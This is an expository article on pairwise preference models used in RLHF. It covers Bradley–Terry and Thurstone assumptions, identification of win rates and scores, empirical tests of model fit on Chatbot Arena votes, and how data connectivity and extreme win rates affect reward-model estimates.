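# Population-level pairwise preference models in AI alignment and what they can identify

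## Pairwise comparisons and the population preference function

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. The developer pools these judgements from many people and fits a statistical model that predicts how people would choose between any two responses. This pairwise preference model describes a population, since no single person supplied all the judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the preference model predicts people would prefer. Psychologists were modelling paired comparisons in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings use the same idea. How much a developer can learn about the annotators from the fitted model depends on its assumptions, several of which are made before fitting.

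Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a pairwise comparison from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM as evidence that such preferences are subjective and depend on context. In the example, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a current source. The annotator chose the second. The record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It does not show why the annotator chose the second response (accuracy, caution and length are all possible reasons), how much better that response was, or whether another annotator would agree.

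### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such records. In the sequence that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the developer first fine-tunes a model on good example answers, then samples pairs of responses from it and has annotators compare them. Next comes a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, its score. The developer fits the scores to the comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that people choose one response over another a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each response y to a prompt x, so as to maximise

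E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

The expectation is over prompts and the responses the policy generates, and r is the score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing like them.

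Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. For any given scores, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this relation to show that the difference between two scores for the same prompt equals β times the difference between the two values of log(π/π_ref). A developer can therefore substitute the log ratios, scaled by β, for the scores and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues point out that it still assumes one score per response and uses the logistic function. DPO cannot learn anything from comparisons that a reward model could not.

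### What a win rate averages over

Both methods learn from the population preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way and requires that P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x). The function's value for one pair of responses is a win rate.

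The outcome of a pairwise comparison can depend on more than which annotator is randomly drawn. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the model. Each value z of the hidden context has its own utilities, u(y, z). The annotator picks the response with the higher utility (a tie counts as half a choice for each), and the win rate is the average of these choices over the distribution of z.

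Most obviously, z can represent who the annotator is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers say they would rather see other material than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers are high-income and every customer answers according to income, the other material has a win rate of 0.8, even though every customer is certain of their preference.

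But z can also stand for a passing error of judgment, redrawn each time the same person compares the same pair, in which case the average includes that person's inconsistency. Or it can stand for unrecorded circumstances, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give the day of the week and the annotators' instructions as examples. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which criterion applied. Annotators can also apply different criteria under the same instruction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

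A win rate averages each person's choices over occasions and circumstances, then averages the results over people. It therefore cannot identify whether variation came from differences between people or from changes in the same person's choices across occasions and circumstances.

### Assumptions already in place

Defining the population preference function requires assuming that every annotator picks one of the two responses, but real annotators may have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that adding a "don't know" option dramatically shifts the distribution of answers. When annotators are forced to choose, the labels from those with no preference look the same as any others.

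The condition that the two directions sum to one also assumes that the order of presentation does not matter, as Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time. The chance that y wins when shown first and the chance that y' wins when shown first then add up to 1.10. Developers can restore the sum by shuffling the order, but position then becomes another hidden circumstance in the average. If a tenth of annotators always pick the first response, shuffling makes them equally likely to pick either one, and a win rate of 80% among everyone else becomes 77% overall.

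A developer wants to know the preferences of the people the model will serve, but the data come from the people who did the labelling. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the differences from an election: the evaluators may not represent the general population, each of them sees only a small subset of the responses, and nothing guarantees which evaluators judge which responses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that a policy trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". The preferences can also change while the developer is measuring them, since annotators' labels drift over time (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

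It is hard to say in general how much this matters in practice. In experiments on two feedback datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These judgments concerned contested, value-laden material, and they acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, particularly when one is clearly better.

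### What the records themselves contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of the population. Let D(x, y, y') be the probability that a record drawn from the data has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y'. Their conditional preference distribution is the probability that y is the chosen response, given that the record compares y with y' on prompt x. By Bayes' rule,

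ω(y ≻ y' | x) = D(x, y, y') / [ D(x, y, y') + D(x, y', y) ].

If 3 records in 10,000 show y beating y' and 1 in 10,000 shows the reverse, ω is 0.75. If the developer had asked about this pair ten times as often, both frequencies would have been ten times higher and ω would still be 0.75, because the formula cancels out how often a pair comes up.

The conditional preference distribution ω depends on who judged the pair. Suppose half the population always prefers y and the other half always prefers y'. If members of the first half supply 90% of the labels for this pair, ω is 0.9, while the population preference function is 0.5. The two are equal when the annotators for each pair are in effect drawn at random from the population of interest and the other assumptions above hold. ω is also defined for records that may have no underlying population, such as those labelled by an AI system or those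 in which somebody produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

If no record compares a pair, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and ω is undefined. This is normal for language models, because a prompt has practically endless possible responses and annotators see only a handful. A fitted model still returns a number for such a pair, but that number comes from the model's assumptions about how the compared pairs relate to the others.

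### When data identify a quantity

Statisticians and economists use the term identification for the question of what an unlimited supply of such records would settle. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified, roughly, if knowing the exact distribution of the data would be enough to determine it. Two values of the quantity are observationally equivalent if some model with the first value and some model with the second, both among those under consideration, produce the same distribution of data. The quantity is identified when no two different values are observationally equivalent. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the textbook condition for a model's parameters, which is that the map from parameters to data distributions must be injective, meaning that different parameters never lead to the same distribution.

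Suppose response A has a 70% win rate against response B. In one possible population, each person picks A with probability 0.7 on each occasion. In another, 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. If we draw annotators at random and record one anonymous comparison from each, with nothing to identify the annotator or link labels from the same person, both populations produce independent labels with a 70% chance of favouring A. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them can distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the broader result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators who differ.

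A model that always answers with A suits everyone in the wavering population about equally well, but in the divided population it gives three people in ten the response they always reject. A system that could tell users apart would do better there. Identification also depends on the kind of data. If the developer could put the same question to the same person twice and the answers were independent, wavering people would give the same answer both times 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while people with fixed preferences would always do so.

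We can learn something about a quantity even when the data don't identify it. Lewbel calls a quantity point identified when the data leave only one possible value. The win rate of a compared pair is point identified, at least for the people who labelled it. Other quantities are identified only up to a transformation, and scores are the standard example. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift, which may differ from prompt to prompt, also leaves the best policy under the KL-regularised objective unchanged. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for training, but it means that scores can't be used to judge whether the answer to one prompt is better than the answer to another.

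In other cases the data give bounds. If A wins 70% of comparisons, the share of people who lean towards A, meaning they choose it more than half the time, can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 100% in the wavering population, and 40% if 40% of people always choose A and the other 60% choose either option with equal probability. If that 60% chose B slightly more often than A, most people would lean towards B, but A would still win about 70% of comparisons.

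Stronger assumptions put tighter bounds on a win rate that has not been measured. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Without further assumptions, A's win rate over C could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If every person ranks the three responses and answers by that ranking, at least 40% of people must put A above B and B above C, so A's win rate over C is between 40% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry model gives a single value of about 84%, but the extra precision comes entirely from the model.

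With 100 labels, an estimated win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels about half a point. More data shrink this sampling error towards zero, but we still can't tell whether individuals waver between the two options or disagree with each other about which is better.

Fitting the wrong model causes a separate problem. Pukdee and colleagues built two synthetic sets of win rates with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, one that the model could represent exactly and one that it could not. They then trained Bradley–Terry models on growing samples. Between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model was right, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it was wrong. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. Part of the final 6.6 points is ordinary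 estimation error, as the 2.8 points in the first case suggest, but the rest would remain however much data was collected. A model without the Bradley–Terry restriction could remove that remaining error by learning the correct win rates from the same records. A more flexible model could not distinguish the two populations behind the 70%, because their records are the same.

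## The Bradley–Terry model and its conditions

The Bradley–Terry model can predict a win rate for a pair that nobody has compared because every win rate depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a win rate of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 2 into 88%. The win rate never reaches 0% or 100%, so no finite scores can represent a pair on which everyone always agrees. If we write γ = e^r for the strength of a response with score r, the model becomes P(y ≻ y' | x) = γ / (γ + γ'), so a response with three times the strength of another beats it 75% of the time.

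Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) collects the justifications that statisticians and psychologists have since found for it. One is that, among all tables of win rates with the same average result for each item, the Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares this justification to the one for the Gaussian distribution. The two classical derivations start from assumptions about choices from menus and about noise.

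### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, the assumption that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose someone choosing among many responses picks A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time. Under the axiom, the odds of A over B are still 2 to 1 when they are the only options, so A wins about 67% of the time. Using the choice probabilities from the full set as the strengths γ gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

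Gérard Debreu objected to the model's independence assumption in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose travellers split evenly between a car and a red bus, and also between the car and a blue bus. Bradley–Terry then gives the two buses equal scores and predicts an even split between them. But if the blue bus is slightly cheaper and otherwise identical, nearly everyone will choose it over the red one, even though the price difference is too small to affect the choice between either bus and the car. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) cites doubts about the independence assumption as a reason to check the model's fit before trusting its output.

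Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the axiom with language models as judges, which let them control the available options. Four judges chose among two or three anonymous answers to each of 200 prompts. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated third answer, the odds of judges choosing the other unrelated answer over the copied one rose by about 10%, so the near-copy had drawn choices mainly from the answer it resembled. Within individual prompts, the average effect was only about 3%, with an interval that included zero. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from combining prompts on which similar models do well or badly together.

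Ordinary preference data can't test the axiom in this way because annotators see only two responses at a time. The data can test only the pairwise formula that the axiom implies.

The noise derivation assumes that each response has a momentary appeal equal to its score plus a random term, and that the response with the greater appeal wins. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, write the resulting win rate as F(r − r'), where F, the noise law, depends on the distribution of the random terms. If those terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many values, their difference follows a logistic distribution and F is the logistic function. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses Gaussian terms instead, so F is the cumulative Gaussian curve.

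The choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry hardly matters for moderate win rates. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 85.3% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 84.5%. If both win rates are 90%, Thurstone's model predicts 99.5% and Bradley–Terry 98.8%, so Bradley–Terry predicts more than twice as many wins for C. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

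Both models give every response the same amount of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model without this restriction, which learns a separate quality distribution for each response. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of one fixed shape. The restriction matters when people either love or hate a response. Its quality distribution would need two peaks, but Bradley–Terry gives it the same spread as a response that everyone finds adequate.

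### Whose noise it is

The random terms can describe people whose own choices vary or people who choose consistently but differ from each other. A win rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. Sun and colleagues spell out the second interpretation because earlier work on human feedback had used the formula without saying what was random.

The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by assuming that each response to a prompt has a fixed value r, to which each annotator adds a personal bias b. The annotator always chooses the response with the higher total. For every prompt and pair of responses, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. If A has a 70% win rate over B, then A's value is 0.85 higher than B's, and the 30% of annotators who choose B have a bias towards B over A that is larger than 0.85.

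These assumptions can hold together if each response has its own independent Gumbel bias, which makes the difference between any two biases logistic. The bias difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both involve the bias for B. They also note that the same formula results if the noise lies in the comparison instead of the annotator, so a good fit can't distinguish these two cases either.

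Calling the personal term b a bias suggests that r is the correct value and that people who disagree are mistaken. But the mathematics is the same if we call r + b the person's utility and r the part that everyone shares.

The assumption about the distribution of b is more substantive. The model can handle annotators disagreeing more about one prompt than another by shrinking all the score differences for that prompt, but it can't do this when disagreement varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Independent biases would also mean that someone's special liking for one terse answer doesn't help predict whether they will like another, which is hard to believe. In the PRISM data, where 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a residual correlation of 0.50 between ratings of answers from two versions of the same model, compared with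 0.14 for unrelated models. When two biases are correlated, they partly cancel in the comparison, so the better response wins more often than the scores imply, as with the two buses.

### What the model requires of a table of win rates

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a win rate p, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two items' scores. These differences add, so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C.

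When both of those win rates are 0.7, each means odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.847. The log-odds of A over C must then be 1.695, which means odds of 49 to 9 and a win rate of 49/58, or about 0.845. In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) give the general formula for win rates p and q as pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q). They stress that the result can't depend on which item links the other two. If a fourth response D also connects A to C, the win rates of A over D and D over C must also give 0.845.

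An unrestricted table for n responses contains n(n−1)/2 separate win rates. The Bradley–Terry model has n scores, but only their differences matter, so it has n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, nine parameters have to account for 45 win rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves exactly when the model can fit tables that omit some pairs. If the comparisons link all the responses and no win rate is 0 or 1, scores that reproduce the win rates exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs.

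A table can have a consistent order and still fail this condition. Suppose A's win rate over C is 0.75 instead of 0.845. Majorities still rank A above B above C, and A still does better against C than against B, but A's log-odds over C fall 0.60 short of the required sum. Spearing and colleagues use this gap as their measure of "intransitivity", although there is no majority cycle. They measure it in log-odds because equal changes in probability can change the odds by very different amounts. Moving from 0.5 to 0.599 raises the odds from 1 to about 1.5, while moving from 0.9 to 0.999 raises them from 9 to 999.

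Reward-model data often contain no loops of comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe the typical dataset as having N prompt–response pairs but only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in only one comparison. With two responses per prompt, Bradley–Terry can match any win rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the comparisons for that prompt can't refute the model.

The restriction comes from the network that produces the scores, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and response. Sharing parameters also lets the model score new text. If a reward model predicts badly, the cause may be the Bradley–Terry formula or the assumptions built into the network about which texts should get similar scores. These two causes are hard to tell apart using data with only one pair per prompt.

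### When winners and losers are independent

Pukdee and colleagues express the condition in terms of the records themselves. With D(x, y, y') again the probability of a record in which y beats y' on prompt x, they prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the win rates in the data exactly when some strictly positive function h satisfies

D(x, y, y') / D(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every compared pair. The left side is the odds of y beating y' in the records. In general these odds could be any number for any pair. The condition is that they factor into a number that belongs to y alone, divided by a number that belongs to y' alone. These numbers are the strengths, and their logarithms are the scores.

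One way of producing records guarantees this. Suppose that for each prompt somebody draws the winning response from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the losing response from a distribution p₋. The probability of a record with y as the winner and y' as the loser is then proportional to p₊(y | x) · p₋(y' | x). Dividing by the probability of the reverse record gives the required form, with

r(x, y) = log [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ].

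If response A makes up 30% of the winning draws and 10% of the losing draws, its strength is 3. If B makes up 20% of each, its strength is 1. Records in which A beats B have probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and records in which B beats A have probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A's win rate against B is therefore 0.06/0.08 = 75%, which matches the Bradley–Terry prediction of 3/(3 + 1).

Pukdee and colleagues mention that developers can produce such data deliberately by taking winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one. Bradley–Terry then fits the data exactly, but the score measures how much more typical a response is of the good generator than of the bad one. The data need not reflect anyone's preferences beyond the choice of generators.

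The theorem's converse says only that if Bradley–Terry represents the win rates in a dataset, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same win rates. Winners and losers in the dataset itself may be dependent. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and every record compares them, with A winning 75% of the time. The winner of each record then determines the loser, so the two are completely dependent, yet Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with scores that differ by log 3. One independent distribution with the same win rate draws A as the winner 75% of the time and draws the loser from A and B with equal probability. Half of its records pair a response with itself, which never happens in the dataset.

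This limits the usefulness of a test suggested by Pukdee and colleagues, which checks whether winners and losers are independent and treats strong violations as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model. Failing the test doesn't show that the model is wrong, because ordinary preference collection, in which a developer samples two responses and an annotator picks the winner, generally makes winners and losers dependent even when every choice follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

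One warning sign is a winning response that somebody made by editing the losing one. If the original never beats its edited version in the records, the observed win rate is 100%, which no finite Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce.

### Tests on votes about language models

Most direct tests of the Bradley–Terry model use Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The scored items here are the language models, so voters compare the same items many times and the comparisons contain many loops.

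Bakshi and colleagues used about 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, another pair from the same lab, or unrelated. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra multiplier on the score difference for each kind of related pair. If Bradley–Terry were right, every multiplier would be 1. For the main analysis, they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

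People judged closely related models more decisively than the models' scores predict, as in Debreu's example. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes (1.14 to 1.34), and 1.12 for other models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

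Ties complicate the test because Bradley–Terry does not allow for them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compared thirty configurations of Bradley–Terry and two models that give ties their own probability, again on Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues repeated their test under different rules for ties and on 135,634 votes about newer models from 2025. The multipliers stayed above 1 throughout, though the multiplier for versions of one model depends heavily on how ties are counted.

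| Relation between the two models | Ties dropped | Ties as a third outcome | Ties as half a win each | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Xing tested the loop condition on a smaller set of Arena votes without singling out any kind of pair in advance. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores could represent and a part that circulates around loops. The circulating part was 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and the share reached 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of the datasets.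 The misfit was real but small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise.

Makur and Singh tested how well scores fitted to Arena votes predict win rates for groups of language models of different sizes. They repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted scores to one half and compared the predicted win rates with those in the other half. They counted a split as evidence of misfit if the discrepancy exceeded the 95th percentile in simulated data. The discrepancy exceeded this threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups and about 60% for a group of 21, under both logistic and Gaussian noise. Some of the misfit may come from voters favouring the first or second answer, because Makur and Singh kept track of which answer appeared first and neither noise law allows for an effect of position.

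None of these tests shows why the Bradley–Terry model fails. Xing favors the explanation that voters consider some comparisons more carefully than others, while Bakshi and colleagues favor the explanation that similar models share most of their noise. But each vote total also combines many prompts and many voters, which could produce the same departures from the model.

It is also uncertain whether the problem carries over from leaderboards to reward models, because a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues suspect that it partly does, since two samples from the same language model are about as similar as responses get. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion alone. They consider the question unresolved.

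### Whether a correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can work even if its probabilities are wrong. A developer who generates sixteen responses and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to rank the responses correctly. Any increasing function of the true values would lead to the same choice.

They therefore replace the logistic assumption with the weaker assumption that annotators choose the truly better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in value grows. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy this, as would many other noise models. Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to the pairwise formula. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from each response alone whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

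The Arena results give this defence some support. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for related models, the order of the leaderboard hardly changed (its rank correlation with the original was 0.9999), even though the original log-odds between related models had been about 9% too close to zero. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which limited how much the correction could change the leaderboard.

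But the weaker assumption still requires a single true order that a majority never contradicts, and the difficulty of a comparison must depend only on the gap in value. Xing shows that the model can misrank items when some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. B's large win over C raises its score enough that the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, even though majorities prefer A to both B and C.

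Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which orders responses as the annotators do will mostly order them correctly, but the proof applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. In their worked example, annotators label between 67.5% and 84.3% of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and how much the responses vary. Even a perfect ordering would agree with the labels no more often than that, so the proof does not apply in any of the cases they calculate.

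Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the best policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce two responses, their scores differ by 1, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but raises that share to 88%. A policy trained by DPO depends on these gaps too, whereas picking the best of sixteen samples requires only a correct order.

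## What comparisons reveal about the scores

RLHF depends on the gaps between scores. A constant added to every score for a prompt doesn't affect them, but a developer also needs to know whether comparisons determine the gaps themselves. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, a single score function r generates every choice, and the records are unlimited. Could a different score function r̃ have produced the same win rates? The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal win rates mean equal score differences:

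r̃(x, y) − r̃(x, y') = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Moving terms across gives r̃(x, y) − r(x, y) = r̃(x, y') − r(x, y'). The two functions therefore differ by the same amount at y as at y'. If comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, they differ by the same amount at every response, and

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The constant for each prompt, c(x), is the only thing that can differ.

Comparisons therefore determine the order of the responses to a prompt, the gaps between their scores, and the win rate of every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. They also determine the best policy under a KL penalty, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities. A developer can also compare two policies by their average scores, as long as both answer the same prompts, because c(x) then adds the same amount to both averages.

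Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't establish whether a response meets an absolute quality threshold. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to decline whenever its best response scores below 2. Raising every score on medical prompts by 3 fits the comparisons equally well, but the assistant would then answer many medical questions it would otherwise have declined. The same problem affects searches for the prompts on which a model does worst. A trained reward model returns a definite score for each response, but the constant added to every score on a given prompt comes from the network and the training procedure. To give a threshold meaning, the developer needs another kind of data, such as judgements of whether each response is acceptable. Comparing responses with "no answer" would also help, but scores from different prompts would then be comparable only if giving no answer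 were equally bad for every prompt.

### Connectivity and margins

If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data determine the score gap within each pair but not the gap between the pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D does not change the predicted win rate for either pair. To determine the gaps between all responses, the graph with responses as points and compared pairs as lines must be connected, so that a path of comparisons links any two responses.

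A connected graph is enough when data are unlimited, but its shape affects how much data a developer needs. Suppose a developer collects 900 comparisons of ten responses that are almost evenly matched. If the responses are compared in a chain, with 100 comparisons for each neighbouring pair, the estimated gap between neighbours has a standard error of about 0.2. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of nine such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.6. Spreading the same 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs gives a standard error of about 0.2 for every gap.

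Reward models share parameters between responses, so they can learn about a pair even if no path of comparisons connects it. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure that allows for this. They take two score functions f and g that the model could represent and calculate

E[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var(f − g).

Here Δf is the difference between the scores f gives two responses. The numerator measures how much Δf and Δg differ, averaged over the training pairs. The denominator measures how much f and g differ on the test responses, ignoring any constant added to all scores for a prompt. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is zero or close to zero, some pair of score functions is nearly identical on the training comparisons but differs on the test responses. When every response has its own free score, connectivity is equivalent to the Fiedler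 value from graph theory, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the margin, the true gap between two scores. It takes about 10,000 comparisons to place a 51% win rate two standard errors above 50%, but about 100 for a 60% win rate. Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly. For any gap k, the bound is the share of pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a penalty that is proportional to 1/(k² · connectivity) and shrinks as the data grow.

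They also measured both factors on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, then tested them all on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback, with new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
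| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but beat both safety-focused datasets, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity to the test data. That is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test responses were the same kind as its own.

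### Win rates near 0 and 1

When one response almost always beats another, it is easy to tell which should score higher but hard to estimate the gap between their scores. Suppose annotators compare two good responses, A and B, only with a poor response C. A beats C 98.01% of the time, and B beats C 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that A beats B about 50% of the time. If A had beaten C 99.99% of the time instead, the implied win rate of A over B would be about 99.5%.

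These numbers come from Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, who imagine two models trained on data in which A beats C 99% of the time. Each model misses that figure by about one percentage point, in opposite directions, and they then disagree completely about A and B. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the higher value, but their formula gives 0.995.)

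The cause is the steepness of the log-odds near 1. Moving from 98.01% to 99.99% raises the score gap between A and C from 3.9 to 9.2. The gap between C and B is −3.9, so the implied gap between A and B rises from about 0 to 5.3. For win rates p of A over C and q of C over B, Xu and Kankanhalli give the rate of change of the implied win rate with respect to p as

q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)².

At p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the rate of change is about 22, so a small error in p becomes an error about 22 times as large. Choosing a different noise law does not remove the problem. They prove that the rate can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing noise law that approaches 0 and 1 at its extremes.

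Unlimited data would still give the right answer, because it would determine the true p and q exactly. With 100 comparisons, though, a response with a true win rate of 98% has about a 13% chance of winning every time, and if it does, the best-fitting score gap is infinite. A response that wins 99.99% of the time loses, on average, only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Comparing two good responses with each other is therefore a more reliable way to find out which is better than comparing each with a bad one.

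### When the noise law is unknown

Even if we know the shape of the noise distribution, comparisons can't separate its scale from the scale of the scores. Doubling every score gap and doubling the noise leaves every win rate unchanged. Bradley–Terry fixes the noise scale by convention, so a gap of 1 always means a 73% win rate. The gap measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may differ from how much better they think it is. Annotators could agree almost unanimously about a spelling correction and split 60–40 over medical advice that matters far more to them.

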